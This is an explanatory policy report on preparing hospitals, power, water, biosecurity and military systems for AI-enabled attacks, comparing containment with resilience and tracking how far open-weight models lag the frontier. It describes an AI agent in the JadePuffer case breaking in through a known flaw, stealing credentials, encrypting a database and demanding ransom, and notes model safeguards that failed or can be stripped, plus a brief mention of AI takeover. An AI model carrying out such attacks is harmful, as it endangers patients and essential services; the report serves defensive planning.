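# Resilience of cyber, biosecurity, infrastructure and defence systems against AI-enabled threats

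## What does resilience to AI-enabled attack mean?

Resilience is a system's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. In an AI-enabled attack, attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) to work faster, more cheaply or with less skill than they otherwise could. The target may be a hospital, a power grid, a disease laboratory or an army's communications.

Concern about such attacks has grown along with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities, or exploitable flaws, in real software. It also finds, on evidence up to December 2025, that criminal groups and state-associated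 attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such AI.

Governments can respond to AI-enabled threats in two broad ways. Containment limits who can develop, obtain or use a dangerous AI capability, while resilience prepares a country for attackers who have the capability anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions to limit warming and adapt to reduce the damage from the warming that still occurs. The paper argues that containment needs to be supplemented with resilience because containment becomes less feasible as training a capable model gets cheaper, and because it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

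Four groups of systems need this preparation: software and networks; essential services such as power, water and hospitals; biosecurity, which covers defences against harmful pathogens and toxins; and the armed forces. Essential services, including the hospitals and laboratories that detect and treat an outbreak, run on software and programmable controllers, so one widely shared flaw can disable several of them at once. Armed forces rely on civilian networks, power and medicine, and a war can also bring attacks on civilian services. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026), for example, reported that US security specialists were preparing in February 2026 for more hacking of health organisations if the United States struck Iran.

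### One hospital under attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. On 19 February 2026, a ransomware attack hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which closed all 35 of its clinics. Lyngaas reported that its doctors lost access to electronic health records and used pen and paper instead. KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026) lists chemotherapy among the cancelled appointments, although the hospitals and emergency departments stayed open. The center had taken all its systems offline as a precaution, and Secure Blink's *Mississippi medical center reopens clinics after disruptive ransomware attack*, from a security vendor's news feed, puts the disruption at nearly nine days. Neither Lyngaas nor KIOS reported a role for AI. The case is still a fair guide to the harm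 an AI-enabled attack could do, because AI mostly changes who can mount such an attack and how fast, and has much less effect on what happens to the hospital afterwards.

An AI company practises containment when it withholds from the public a model that is good at breaking into networks. The hospital's staff have no part in that decision.

Hardening means changing a system to make it more difficult to attack successfully, and it happens inside the hospital's own network. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) defines hardening as any process that reduces vulnerabilities and mitigates potential risks. It also cites a narrower definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers only fixing known flaws and turning off nonessential services. Repairing an exposed server counts as hardening under both definitions, while asking staff to confirm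 each login with a second device counts only under the broader one.

Hardening is the part of resilience that resists attack. The other parts address what happens if hardening fails. According to Dark Reading's *NIST cyber resiliency framework extended to include critical infrastructure controls*, the NIST framework assumes that an attacker already has access to the system or will gain it at some point. NIST therefore asks that a resilient information system keep its essential functions going "even if in a degraded or debilitated state" and return to effective operation in a time that suits its mission. The use of pen and paper in Mississippi is a good example. Paper is slower than an electronic record, but the emergency rooms stayed open, and the doctors had drilled for working without computers.

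A hospital with a well-defended network can therefore still have little resilience. If its staff have never worked on paper, it stops running when an attacker does get in. A hospital can also have the opposite problem, recovering skilfully from each attack but suffering more of them because it never repairs the flaws that let the attackers in.

Security teams often speak of "containing" an intrusion, meaning stopping its spread through a network, which is unrelated to the containment of AI capabilities. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) describes a breach in October 2026 that the university's health system detected at around 11:30 in the morning. About 40 minutes later, administrators asked healthcare staff to shut down and unplug their computers and turn off the Wi-Fi on mobile devices. The hospitals diverted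 ambulances and cancelled that day's clinic appointments, then announced the same day that all hospitals were open and that clinics would resume the next day. It was still unclear whether the attackers had encrypted anything. Shutting down systems in this way helps a hospital absorb an attack, but the shutdown itself interrupts care.

### Software flaws, AI models and physical controls

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a way of using it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. A patch protects only those who install it, so a hospital can remain exposed long after the flaw becomes widely known. A zero-day vulnerability is one the supplier does not yet know about, so called because the supplier has had zero days to prepare a patch.

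The cloud security firm Sysdig claims that an operation it named JadePuffer is the first case of ransomware in which AI carried out the attack from start to finish. According to TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, the AI agent got in through a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then collected passwords, encrypted a production database and demanded a ransom. When one login attempt failed, the agent found a way round the problem in 31 seconds. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, wrote that none of the individual techniques was novel or sophisticated.

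The phrase "from start to finish" overstates the AI agent's role. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports Clark's later clarification that a human set up the operation, pointed it at its victim and provided its servers. Humans had also obtained the database credentials in an earlier compromise. The agent did the technical work in between. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a similar division of labour between a human operator and an AI agent in a ransomware attack on schools. Both accounts come from firms that sell security products, and two cases are little evidence of how common such attacks are.

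The most useful detail for a hospital is that the Langflow vulnerability was already known. The server's owner could have fixed it before the attack, and ordinary hardening would have applied as it does against a human intruder. The main difference was the time available. Clark expects that AI agents will be able to try every old vulnerability on every exposed machine with almost no effort, so a hospital could no longer count on attackers overlooking a forgotten server.

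Sysdig has not disclosed which AI model the attackers used, but Financial Express reports that researchers at Microsoft suspect an open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close an abuser's account. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards.

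So far the hospital has lost only information, but an attack could also affect its operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration. NIST's *operational technology* entry gives building management, fire control and physical access systems as examples, all of which a large hospital is likely to have, and NIST notes elsewhere that OT exists in all critical infrastructures. An attack on OT calls for different preparations from an attack on records, because staff can write prescriptions on paper but have no such substitute for the refrigeration that keeps vaccines cold.

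### The chain from development to impact

Containment, hardening and recovery act at different points on the path to harm, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into five steps. In development, somebody creates an AI capability. In diffusion, it becomes available to users. In use, somebody applies it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. Initial harm is the first harmful event that results. In a deliberate attack, this is the success of the attacker's opening move. Impact is what follows from that event, measured for example in lives, money or damage to national security.

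Capability-modifying measures, such as containment, act before development or diffusion and change which AI systems exist and who can get them. Measures that act on use, initial harm and impact take the spread of the capability as given, and Bernardi and colleagues call these adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly. Defence reduces the initial harm when harmful use occurs. Remedy reduces the impact that follows after the initial harm. The table gives an example of a measure at each step of the chain for a hospital.

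| Step | What happens | Kind of measure | One measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can break into networks | Capability-modifying | The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with an attack |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Capability-modifying | The company offers the model only through its own servers and closes the accounts of abusers |
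| Use | The criminals direct the model at a hospital | Avoidance | Governments cooperate to trace and prosecute ransomware groups |
| Initial harm | The attack gets in and locks the patient records | Defence | The hospital's IT staff patch the exposed server |
| Impact | Clinics close and treatment stops | Remedy | The hospital rebuilds its records from copies that it keeps offline |

Bernardi and colleagues put prosecution in the row for use, even though a trial comes after the attack, because its main value is to deter attacks. Military strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Avoidance can also take the form of deterrence by denial, which means keeping from the attacker something the attack requires. In the JadePuffer case, the agent relied on stolen database credentials, and a victim who had changed them in time would have made its work harder, whatever model it ran on.

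Whether a measure counts as defence or remedy depends on which event the analyst calls the initial harm. In the table, it is the locking of the records. The analyst could equally choose the moment of entry, and then barriers between the parts of a hospital's network would count as remedy, because they limit what an intruder does once inside. Bernardi and colleagues accept this looseness and advise choosing the use, harm or impact of interest and working out the other steps from there. For a hospital, the category of each measure matters less than using the table to check whether any step has no measure against it.

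Recent cases suggest that paying a ransom may not recover a victim's data. The impact row is the easiest to leave empty because victims may assume they can pay as a last resort. In April 2026 an attack forced Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts to divert ambulances, and the hospital expected to work on paper for two more weeks. Hughes reports in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* that a group called Anubis claimed responsibility, and that its software has a mode that overwrites files instead of encrypting them. The hospital's owner has not confirmed the group's involvement. In the JadePuffer attack, nobody saved the decryption key, so payment could not have recovered the data. Backups that the attacker cannot reach would help in both situations.

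The effects can also last far longer than the attack. The Record reported that South London and Maudsley, a British health service trust, was still without its pathology systems in early 2026 after an attack. Staff relied on paper and manual uploads, and the trust estimated that 161,560 pathology reports were delayed in reaching patient records.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

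Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience by four abilities. When general-purpose AI causes a shock or other harm, a resilient society can resist it, absorb it, recover and adapt. For cyberattacks, their example of resistance is regularly searching for vulnerabilities. To absorb an attack, an organisation isolates infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations running. It recovers by restoring offline backups, without paying a ransom. Adaptation reduces vulnerability to later attacks and includes reporting incidents to qualified bodies so that others can learn from them. For biological threats, Bengio and colleagues class screening orders for synthetic DNA as resistance and vaccine stockpiles as a means of recovery.

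These abilities fit the causal chain fairly well. Resistance includes avoidance and defence, while absorption and recovery are forms of remedy. Adaptation is harder to match to the chain because Bernardi and colleagues use the word for every measure that acts after a capability has spread. They reserve "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means repeating a cycle of three tasks: assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they worked.

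Other definitions differ on whether resilience includes resisting an attack. NIST's *cyber resiliency* entry includes it, as the ability to anticipate and withstand attacks. The main text of the International AI Safety Report also includes it, but the report's glossary lists only absorbing, adapting and recovering. If resilience excludes resisting attacks, a hospital's spending on patches falls outside its resilience budget, and officials may compare backup plans only with one another when they should compare them with patching.

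Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content remain at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence that they work against AI-related harm, and the examples they list come from precedents that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health does suggest that preparation reduces vulnerability and improves recovery. It also shows how weakness in one service delays another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work.

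Hospitals are better placed than most, because real attacks have already tested their fallback procedures many times. But those attacks mostly hit one victim at a time, and the fallback is often to send patients to nearby hospitals. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico could turn ambulances away because other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe took its patients. Financial Express raises the theoretical possibility that one criminal with AI agents could run hundreds of ransomware campaigns simultaneously. If several of them hit hospitals in the same region on the same day, ambulances would have nowhere nearby to take patients.

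## Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from attackers, and for how long?

Developers and governments can keep a dangerous AI capability from most attackers for a while. Recent measurements suggest that the delay is often three to seven months after a frontier model first has the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why containment cannot last. She uses "nonproliferation" to mean containment with no end date, as in the treaties that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

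Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She disagrees that the only answer is to keep capable models out of reach. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising.
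2. Once one model has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching that level again falls quickly.
3. A terrorist needs a fixed level of performance, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and can do without the best model.
4. A government that wants to block that level must therefore watch more and more people and cheaper and cheaper hardware, so its controls become more invasive and less effective.

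To illustrate the last step, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but in AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later.

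### Do the premises hold?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share Toner's first premise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper she is answering, they write that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, which makes the frontier fairly easy to monitor. Toner therefore thinks export controls on AI chips could realistically limit who trains these models, though they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

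Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, support the second premise. It combines many tests into one capability score and estimates the computing power used to train each model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025. Ten months later, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored 145 with an estimated 7.5 times less computing power. The margins of error overlap, so it is safest to treat the two models as equally capable.

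Running costs can fall even faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and what an attacker pays may differ.

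The third premise is weaker for software than for biology. The skill an attacker needs to enter a network depends on how well the owner has defended it. If defenders use this year's models to find and repair their flaws, attackers using last year's model may no longer get in. Toner accepts in a footnote that this can work to some extent in some cases. The level of capability that endangers a hospital's systems rises over time only if the hospital keeps repairing them. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way.

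This conclusion is about the long run, and restrictions may still work well for a few months. They can also do harm from the first day. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that Anthropic took two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 to comply with a US export-control directive. Defenders lost access to the models too. Executives and security experts, including representatives of Adobe and Nvidia, urged the government to lift the order, arguing that it would ultimately help America's adversaries. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government later debated banning open-weight models and decided against it. The United States has so far avoided the most invasive controls and has accepted that some capabilities will get past its existing ones.

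### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and they propose three kinds of barrier.

The first barrier is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm the chips were still there. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that a chip reports its location and shuts down if someone moves it to the wrong country. The second barrier is information security, which protects a model's parameters from theft by hackers or leaks by employees. The third is safeguards on the models that the public can use. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who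 want access to sensitive biology. Some models withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round these safeguards.

The paper's best argument is that rival powers have cooperated on dangerous materials before. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and no government gains if terrorists can make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on publishing the parameters of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This is far narrower than controlling AI in general. A few months of delay may also help more against a pandemic than against ransomware, because a single successful attack would do so much more harm.

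The authors concede that protecting model parameters against a superpower's spies is implausible, because it could take years and would drive out the foreign researchers US companies depend on. They accept this because they expect superpowers to deter one another, whereas terrorists may not respond to threats. But a superpower's companies can also publish their models, which terrorists could then use. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Chinese laboratories led in open-weight AI for most of 2026. The proposed ban would work only if China agreed to and enforced it.

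Toner disagrees with the paper less than she appears to, since she has no objection to the three barriers as part of a wider strategy. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, appear to want indefinite restriction, and the falling cost of any given capability is a strong argument against that.

### Does restriction rely on a single chokepoint?

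Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add a second objection in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, the developers of capable models. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a country that had prepared no other defences. Resilience spreads defences across society, so no single failure removes them all.

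Secrecy, safeguards and limits on chips are less independent barriers than they appear, because publishing a capable model weakens all three. The model is no longer secret, users can strip out its safeguards, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some barriers outside AI would remain. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can act on those now.

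Kapoor and Narayanan's essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. They had argued earlier that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects arrive gradually. Thompson agrees about jobs, since US growth is average and unemployment is below 5%, but he disagrees about safety, because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers do not foresee. In his view, an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

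Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They fear that such measures would escalate from restricting chips to restricting open-weight models and then the movement of researchers. They also cite earlier restrictions that governments had to abandon. The United States once imposed export controls on encryption software, a technology that now protects online banking, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software.

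Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience is the history of software security. Automated programs have been better than humans at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders became their main users and had deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested. This is good evidence that defenders can adapt, but weaker evidence that they can do so within months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

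Thompson's worry also applies in a different form. Restricting a capability takes only an order from the president, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is poor at all of these. If governments keep failing to prepare, they are likely to impose restrictions in an emergency, when those restrictions will be harsher and less effective.

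### How far behind are open-weight models?

No one can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the time these models take to catch up with closed ones is a useful measure of how long containment lasts.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. This test is lenient, since the open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of recalculations on resampled test results. When the researchers required an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies do not always release their best models.

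In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking specifically. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so by its measure the gap was closing. Epoch AI's average lag had instead grown from three months to four.

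AISI warns against applying its result to abilities other than hacking. Lags vary by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI also says its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

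The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. According to The Decoder, its safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

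How far a model lags behind the frontier matters less to a poorly defended organisation. The two agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it network access. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among the open-weight releases of July 2026. That level of capability can therefore no longer be kept from people who might attack, for example, a small clinic with old, unpatched servers.

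Later figures fall in a similar range. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would shrink the lag if it continued. Nvidia and the US start-up Reflection released open-weight models in October. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures are based on general capability, and the lag in hacking could be longer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

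### Which defences can be ready in time?

Toner calls the time between recognising a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available the adaptation buffer. The buffer has two parts. Notice is the time between a clear forecast of the capability and the first frontier model that has it. Lag is the time from that model to a widely available equivalent. A defensive measure is ready in time only if

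**lead time < notice + lag**

where the lead time runs from the decision to act until the measure is in place. The condition assumes that somebody decides on the day of the forecast, and every month of hesitation uses up a month of the buffer.

Suppose a hospital can install a software patch within one month of learning of a flaw, a health ministry needs 12 months to buy and distribute a stockpile of respirators, and a water company needs 60 months to replace its industrial controllers because it can shut down only a few pumping stations each year. The table applies AISI's lag of four to seven months to these illustrative lead times, first with no notice and then with a year's notice.

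| Measure | Assumed lead time | No notice (buffer of 4 to 7 months) | 12 months' notice (buffer of 16 to 19 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 1 month | Ready 3 to 6 months early | Ready 15 to 18 months early |
| Respirator stockpile | 12 months | 5 to 8 months late | Ready 4 to 7 months early |
| New industrial controllers | 60 months | 53 to 56 months late | 41 to 44 months late |

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: better forecasting and a modest delay in the spread of the capability. Forecasting would help the respirator stockpile more, since a further three months of delay without advance warning would still leave it two to five months late. Such forecasts are possible. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had stated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

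No plausible delay in attackers getting these capabilities would give the water company enough time to replace its controllers after a warning. It would finish years too late, so it has to start replacing them before anyone has identified a specific threat. Until the new ones are in place, it needs cheaper protection that it can install quickly, such as barriers between the controllers and the internet.

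The calculation is cruder than real planning. AISI's lag applies to hacking, and the lag for biological capabilities could be quite different. A half-complete stockpile still protects many nurses, and controllers that arrive late still protect against later attacks. An attack could also come before the buffer ends, because a foreign government may build or steal the capability sooner.

### When the buffer fails

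Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail in several ways, the first being very fast AI progress. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, their buffers would overlap, and the same hospital technicians and health officials would have to prepare for all of them at once. She does not "particularly like our chances" in such a world.

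Somebody might also discover a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking. If those models are already public, attackers could use the new capability immediately and without warning. Özcan and colleagues warn that because nobody systematically tests models for dangerous abilities before publication, society may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release. In both cases, a country would have to rely on the defences it had already built.

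Toner's argument does not cover AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. People have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

### What staged release can still buy

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group of approved users first, and offers it to the public later or with stronger safeguards. For example, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on 9 November. The public can buy Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is largely limited to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks.

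This arrangement lets defenders work with a capability before most attackers have it. Toner values the existing delay between private frontier models and their open equivalents for a similar reason. Withholding a model also lengthens the lag if competitors catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's answers, but not if they make the same discoveries independently.

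Özcan and colleagues propose a similar test for open-weight models, under which developers would publish a model's parameters only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. They also identify the main weakness of voluntary staging, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Everyone's buffer is therefore only as long as the least cautious capable developer allows.

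On 27 August 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, said the signatories had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed.

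The letter gives no end date for the window. Based on AISI's figure for the lag, open-weight models would match the best models of that August between late December 2026 and late March 2027. That is roughly consistent with Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which described organisations as having only months to prepare.

The signatories call on every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an ongoing incident and to repair its most dangerous weaknesses first. They want security companies to make AI-based defences usable by the operators of essential services, and governments to pay for defence where those operators lack money or staff. They also want AI companies to provide funding, training and access to their models. The signatories do not ask any developer to delay or withhold a model, and many of them sell the models and security products they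 recommend. Still, their warning is consistent with AISI's independent measurements.

The letter also covers equipment that operators cannot change within the window. If patching a system would disrupt an essential service, the signatories recommend protecting the unpatched machine in other ways, known as "compensating controls", and testing that these work. A water company that needs five years to replace its controllers could add these protections much sooner.

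## Which national systems are most exposed?

If defenders have only months before capable attack tools spread, governments must decide which systems to protect first. The order depends on whether they give more weight to the likelihood of an event or to the harm it would do. Hospitals, water companies and small public bodies are the most likely victims of an attack, while a biological or nuclear disaster would do the most harm. Electricity ranks fairly high on both.

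### Five criteria and ten systems

Five questions help to compare systems as different as a town council and a missile force:

1. AI's help: how much cheaper, faster or easier does AI make an attack?
2. Reach: how easily can an attacker get to the system, for example over the internet or through a supplier?
3. Weakness: how many known flaws, outdated machines or missing protections does the system already have?
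4. Repair: how long does the owner need to remove a weakness or restore a damaged system?
5. Spread: how far does the harm travel beyond the first victim?

A small water company may run 20-year-old controllers that a contractor can adjust from home. These controllers are easy for attackers to reach, insecure and slow to repair, but if they fail, only the company's own customers lose water.

In the table, "high" always means more exposed, so a high rating for repair means repair is slow. An asterisk marks a judgement, usually inferred from similar systems. The other ratings are based on incidents, tests or official findings.

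| System | AI's help | Reach | Weakness | Repair | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | High* | High | High* | High* | Low* |
| Electricity | Medium* | High | High | High* | High |
| Hospitals | High* | High | High | High | Medium |
| Telecommunications | Medium* | High | Medium* | Medium* | High |
| Finance | Medium* | Medium* | Low* | Medium* | High* |
| Transport | Medium* | High | Medium* | Medium* | Medium |
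| Local government | High* | High* | High* | Medium* | Low* |
| Widely used software | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Biosecurity | Medium* | Low* | High* | High* | High |
| Military and nuclear | Medium* | Low* | Medium* | High* | High* |

Of the 50 ratings, 32 are based on judgement, including nine of the ten for how much AI helps attackers, because victims rarely know whether their attackers used AI. The tenth is the rating for software, where researchers can directly test how well AI models find flaws.

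### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. Its forecasts use terms that stand for fixed ranges of probability. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the centre's assessors belong to the UK government's intelligence assessment profession. On that profession's scale, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

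The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure (the systems that provide essential services). It considers it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. In June 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, had used the weaker term "likely" when he warned that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

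These forecasts predict that attackers will use AI, not that they will cause power cuts. "Highly likely" also leaves a 10% to 20% chance that no such ransomware attack happens by 2028. Headlines left out this uncertainty, including ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). So did the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, which describes the UK as "facing" the attacks within two years.

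Horne blames the danger on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes his examples, such as "end-of-life systems kept running for just one more year" and services bought on price alone. AI lets attackers find such weaknesses at a previously impossible scale. The NCSC's incident records support him. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, misusing a valid account, or sending a deceptive message. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, from the technology trade body techUK, adds that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

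The review, which covers September 2025 to August 2026, is good evidence about the past year but weaker evidence about the next. Closed models' hacking ability jumped only in April 2026, and open-weight models lag by months, so most of the incidents happened before many attackers could have had that level of help.

The NCSC's totals also do not show serious attacks rising yet. It classed 80 of the 337 incidents it handled as nationally significant. A year earlier the figure was 204 of 429, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The fall could reflect fewer serious attacks or a change in how the agency counts them. Horne's "unprecedented rise" in incidents is a forecast for the coming months.

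Reports disagree about another much-quoted figure, the number of state-linked attacks on UK infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* dates the attacks to January to May 2026, which is 40 a month. Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*, a Bulgarian report, gives just over 200 incidents for the year to May, about 75% of them linked to states, which is about 13 state-linked attacks a month.

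### Evidence for the ratings

Widely used software rates high because a flaw in one product exposes everyone who runs it. CPO Magazine reports that the NCSC's 2025 review traced 29 of the incidents the agency handled to just three flaws, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft. In 2026 the NCSC sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to ABC News. Difficulty of repair rates only medium because suppliers can often write a patch quickly, but techUK notes that even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

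Hospitals have the clearest record of harm, including clinic closures in Mississippi and the long loss of pathology systems at South London and Maudsley. They also share suppliers. According to Today in the Markets, ransomware at Synnovis, a laboratory services company, disrupted care for thousands of patients at large London hospitals. Because of these shared suppliers, the rating for spread is medium, even though each hospital serves a limited area.

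Water and electricity systems rely on operational technology that owners replace slowly. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector has many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern protections. AI's help to attackers rates higher for water than for electricity because a small water company may have no security staff, so an unskilled attacker with a good AI model could succeed, while causing a large blackout takes far more coordination.

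Both attacks and accidents have disrupted transport. A cyber incident delayed flights at several European airports in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). In November 2026 US authorities halted air traffic nationwide, and passengers slept in airports. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transport secretary blamed an improperly configured router in testimony to the Senate. Because this was an accident, it does not show how likely an attack is, but it does show that a fault in a single device can stop air traffic across a country.

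Local government relies on outdated technology, as larger bodies do, but has less money to replace it. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-based defence, while poorer ones fall behind and become more attractive targets. The ransomware attack on European schools in November 2026 is consistent with this expectation, but it is only one case. The damage from an attack on a council or school is mostly local.

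Finance rates low for weakness because banks can afford good security, but a failure would spread widely because almost every business needs payments to work. All five ratings for finance are judgements.

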